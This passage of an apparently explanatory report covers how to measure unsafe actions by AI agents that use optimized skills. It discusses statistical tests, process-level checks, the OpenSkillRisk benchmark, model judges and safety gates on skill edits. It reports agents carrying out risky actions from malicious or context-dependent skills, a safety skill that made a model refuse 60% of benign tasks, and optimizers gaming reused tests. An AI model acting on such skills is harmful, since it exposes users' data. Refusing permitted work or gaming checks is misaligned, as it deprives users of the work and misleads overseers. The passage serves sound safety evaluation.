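| | Safe with skills | Unsafe with skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without skills | 101 | 50 | 151 |
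| Unsafe without skills | 11 | 154 | 165 |
| Total | 112 | 204 | 316 |

The unsafe share rose from 165 of 316 (52.2%) to 204 of 316 (64.6%). McNemar's test uses only the 61 requests whose outcome changed. If skills made no difference, a change from safe to unsafe would be as likely as the reverse. With *b* = 50 changes to unsafe and *c* = 11 changes to safe, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 39² / 61 = 24.9

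A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The 95% interval for the increase is about 8 to 17 percentage points.

The evidence is weaker on AgentHarm than on household tasks. Household tasks accounted for 28 of the changes to unsafe and 5 of the changes to safe. AgentHarm, whose online tools are closer to the shop's, accounted for 14 and 6, a difference that chance could explain.

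The test also doesn't show that skills caused all 50 changes. If an agent has an even chance of acting unsafely on some request, its second run will be unsafe half the time after a safe first run, with or without a skill. Feng and colleagues found that outcomes differed on 6% to 8% of tasks between two runs with identical skills. At that rate, 19 to 25 of the 316 requests would change by chance, about half from safe to unsafe. The shop should measure this variation directly by running the no-skill version more than once.

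Repeated runs can also reveal whether the model changed during the test. If the shop finished all its no-skill runs on Monday, and the provider updated the model on Tuesday before the skill runs began, the result of McNemar's test would include the effect of the update as well as the skill. Doing the runs with and without the skill in random order, and repeating the no-skill runs throughout the test, would help separate the two effects.

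In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never completed the harmful objective, so comparing attack success alone would have missed them.

### When a test finds nothing

Now suppose the optimized skill produces no unsafe action in 140 independent test runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

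*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 2.1%

At 10,000 runs a day, that would be about 210 unsafe runs. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe runs is roughly 3/*n*, so the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the agent acts unsafely no more than once a day on average.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If all 140 test requests were harmful but only 1% of the shop's daily requests are, the 2.1% limit would mean up to about two unsafe runs a day on harmful requests, plus an unknown number on the rest. Repeating 14 requests ten times each would give weaker evidence than testing 140 different requests, because an agent that handles a request safely once will probably handle it safely again.

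For the most serious errors, the shop can't rely only on testing the agent. It also needs limits in code, such as the cap on refund amounts, which it can test directly.

### Checking the steps behind a correct result

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the agent followed its skill. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) tested this with two business skills at IBM. One divides a company's revenue among nine software applications according to their use of computing resources. The other also calculates each application's costs and productivity.

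The researchers ran two versions each of a revenue skill and a productivity skill with three models in two harnesses, ten times per combination, for 240 runs. A separate script called the same data sources as the agent to work out the expected results. The researchers then used 104 checks for the revenue skill and 80 for the productivity skill to examine the final figures, the choice of tools, their inputs, the order of calls and the stored data.

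Of the 175 runs in which all the final figures were correct, 162 (92.6%) failed at least one other check. Of the 164 runs that passed a broader test of the final state, 151 (92.1%) failed a check on the steps the agent took. In 24 of the 120 revenue runs, a main failure was that the agent did not read its stored data back from the database, which is similar to announcing a refund without checking its status.

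The 92.6% is the share of runs that failed at least one check, not the rate of dangerous behavior. With so many checks, even a careful agent will usually fail one. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 104 checks would fail at least one in 96% of runs. Some checks may also have penalized harmless choices. In 71 runs, a main failure was using a tool outside the approved list, sometimes only a harness utility, although removing this check left the count of 162 unchanged. Other failures revealed rules that the skill had never stated. The study did not rate the severity of each deviation, so the shop should choose a few essential steps, such as getting consent, and report those separately.

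The checks are reusable because they contain placeholders instead of fixed values. For the refund skill, a check could require the amount in `issue_refund` to match the amount the customer accepted, whichever order is being refunded. Vo and colleagues used the same set of checks for each skill across every version, model and harness. If the checks had used fixed values, at least one value would have been outside its permitted range in 80 of the 120 productivity runs.

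The study's results also support repeating tests after a change of harness. With a shortened version of the revenue skill, the share of checks GPT-5.6-Sol passed was 1.2 percentage points higher in Claude Code but 12.9 points lower in Codex. However, the study did not test a skill before and after an actual tool update, and it included no harmful requests or runs without a skill. Its data came from a single set of applications, and 83 runs had at least one tool or harness error.

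The average run cost $3.58. At that price, testing 100 requests three times with each of the three versions would cost about $3,200. If this is too expensive, a shop could run a short set of essential tests on every edit and the full plan on any version it intends to release.

### OpenSkillRisk

Tests of ordinary workflows don't show how an agent handles a risky skill. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from 263 skills in two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious. The other 124 are risky only in context, because their actions would be acceptable if the user had authorized them. One sends documents to an outside service when the user has asked only for a local guide based on internal material.

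Liu and colleagues tested 15 combinations of 13 models and three harnesses. Each skill comes with a harmless request that the agent can complete without the risky action. The agent works in a sandbox with fake passwords and imitations of outside services. Their main measure, which they call attack success, counts any risky action the agent attempts, even if the sandbox blocks it, so it is closer to an unsafe action rate.

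That rate ranged from 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. The average across the combinations was 22.0% for plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for skills that were risky in context. Newer models may do better.

For three models, the researchers ran the same tasks without the skill:

| Model | Malicious skills: without → with | Contextual risks: without → with |
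|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2.2% → 29.5% | 16.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% → 40.3% | 25.0% → 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% → 15.8% | 5.6% → 25.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash acted unsafely on 47.6% of the contextual tasks with a skill, but also on a quarter of them without one. A tester who ran the tasks only with the skill would have attributed the whole 47.6% to it.

Agents with similar unsafe rates can also differ greatly in usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code acted unsafely in 17.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in Codex in 19.4%. But Claude warned the user and abandoned the task in 38.4% of runs. GPT-5.4 never did this, and in 73.8% of runs it warned the user and finished the task safely.

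A safeguard can improve one measure while making another much worse. Loading an additional safety skill before each task cut Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate from 20.5% to 7.2%, but in a separate test with 40 benign skills, the model with this safeguard unnecessarily blocked or refused 60% of the tasks.

OpenSkillRisk does not test optimized skills, and all its user requests are harmless. Most requests name the skill, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would choose it unprompted. Each combination ran each task only once. OpenSkillRisk also revised tasks that failed to expose the intended risk in trial runs, so its rates describe a deliberately difficult set of tasks, not everyday use of marketplace skills.

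### How far to trust a model judge

Most of the studies here use language models to judge at least some of the results, because fixed checks cannot settle every question and having people read every run is impractical for most teams.

Mao and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators on 450 runs from the misevolution benchmark. Grok-4.5 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 93.56% of the runs, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 93.78%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person. The pairwise figure implies that one annotator dissented on 42 runs and all three agreed on the rest, so the average annotator matched the majority on 96.9% of runs. Grok-4.5 therefore differed from the majority about twice as often as the average annotator, although each annotator's own label counted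 toward that majority.

A judge's missed violations and false alarms also affect the risk estimate differently. Of the 180 runs that people labeled harmful, Grok-4.5 missed 12 and the original judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 18. If a judge misses 10% of unsafe runs, as Gemini 3 Flash did, and reports no violations in 140 runs, a true violation rate of up to about 2.4% is still plausible, compared with 2.1% for a judge that misses none.

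False alarms become the larger problem when unsafe runs are rare. Grok-4.5 flagged 17 of the 270 harmless runs. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily runs were unsafe, it would flag about 717 runs at the same error rates, and only 93 of those would be unsafe. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so ordinary runs might cause fewer false alarms. Still, the shop should have people review a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs before it reports a rate.

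The measured unsafe rate can depend on which model acts as the judge. When Liu and colleagues rescored some of the contextual tasks, GLM 5.1's unsafe rate was 33.1% with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini as the judge, 25.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the difference arose because Gemini made no tool calls in 64.5% of its completed judgments, so it had not opened the files that contained the evidence. A harness could reject such judgments automatically.

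The material given to the judge should also not reveal which version of the skill it is grading. Zhang and colleagues withheld the skill text and the name of the test condition from their judge, and used fixed checks wherever the record contained enough information to answer the question.

### Safety as a condition for accepting an edit

Once the shop can measure unsafe actions, it can make safety a condition of passing the validation gate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that an update's success shows it is useful but does not by itself justify wider use. The gate would then require separate evidence that an update is useful and that it is safe to use more widely.

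Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, offer a template. Their gate runs SkillOpt's current and edited skills on the same validation tasks. It counts the wins *w*, which only the edited skill solves, and the regressions *ℓ*, which only the current skill solves. If the current skill solves *n* tasks, the gate accepts the edit only when all three conditions hold:

- *w* − λ*ℓ* > 0, where λ ≥ 1 sets how heavily a regression counts
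- an exact version of McNemar's test, adjusted for λ, gives a *p*-value below a chosen level
- *ℓ* / *n* ≤ τ, where τ caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break

With λ = 1, eight wins and no regressions would pass the statistical test at the usual 5% level, but five wins and three regressions would not. Across 20 model-benchmark combinations, this gate reduced regressions in 19 and raised the final score by an average of 8.7 points over SkillOpt's own gate. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4, the regression rate fell from 42.8% to zero.

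These regressions are lost task successes, not unsafe actions, but the shop could apply the same idea to safety. In addition to a reliable gain in task success, it could require

*K*(*s′*) = 0 and *U*(*s′*) ≤ κ

Here *K*(*s′*) is the number of essential safety tests that the edited skill fails, *U*(*s′*) is the 95% upper limit on its unsafe action rate, and κ is a ceiling that the shop sets in advance. An edit that removed the confirmation step would fail, no matter how much it raised the average. Requiring higher task success would stop the optimizer from meeting the safety conditions by making the agent refuse everyone.

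The upper limit matters because a small test can easily miss an increase in harm. With 140 clean runs on harmful requests, *U* is 2.1%, so no skill could meet a 1% ceiling, which would take about 300 clean runs. A fixed ceiling also prevents small losses from adding up. If the gate instead allowed each edit to raise the unsafe action rate by one percentage point over the previous version, ten edits could raise it by ten points.

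Other designs protect rare but important behavior in similar ways. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes barring any decline on a protected set of safety measures. *ETA* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical environments, rejects updates that reduce safety and does not let the model that proposes updates rewrite the safety rules. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) tests skills alone and then together, because two skills that each pass alone may still conflict.

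### Tests the optimizer never sees

A safety test becomes less informative once the gate uses it repeatedly. Suppose the test catches one kind of unsafe edit 90% of the time. If the optimizer proposes 20 such edits and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their gate, which controls the error rate for a single comparison but not for a whole run that reuses the validation set.

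The shop therefore needs another set of safety tests that neither the optimizer nor the gate uses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* takes this approach in simulated trading, freezing an agent's skills at several points during learning and testing them on tasks never used to update them. Compared with an agent that did not learn, SkillOpt's skills raised the score by 0.76 when the hidden tasks resembled the practice tasks, but lowered it by 0.27 when the tasks differed more. The shop's hidden refund tests should therefore include new situations, such as a partial return or a payment in euros, as well as new names and order numbers.

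Test answers can leak into the skill even if the tests are kept in a separate folder. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate gate agent to inspect every edited file for leaked test data and reject edits that exceed a set limit. The shop must also control what its staff give the optimizer. If a developer gives it the conversation from a failed hidden test to learn from, that conversation becomes a training task, and the shop must write a new test to replace it.
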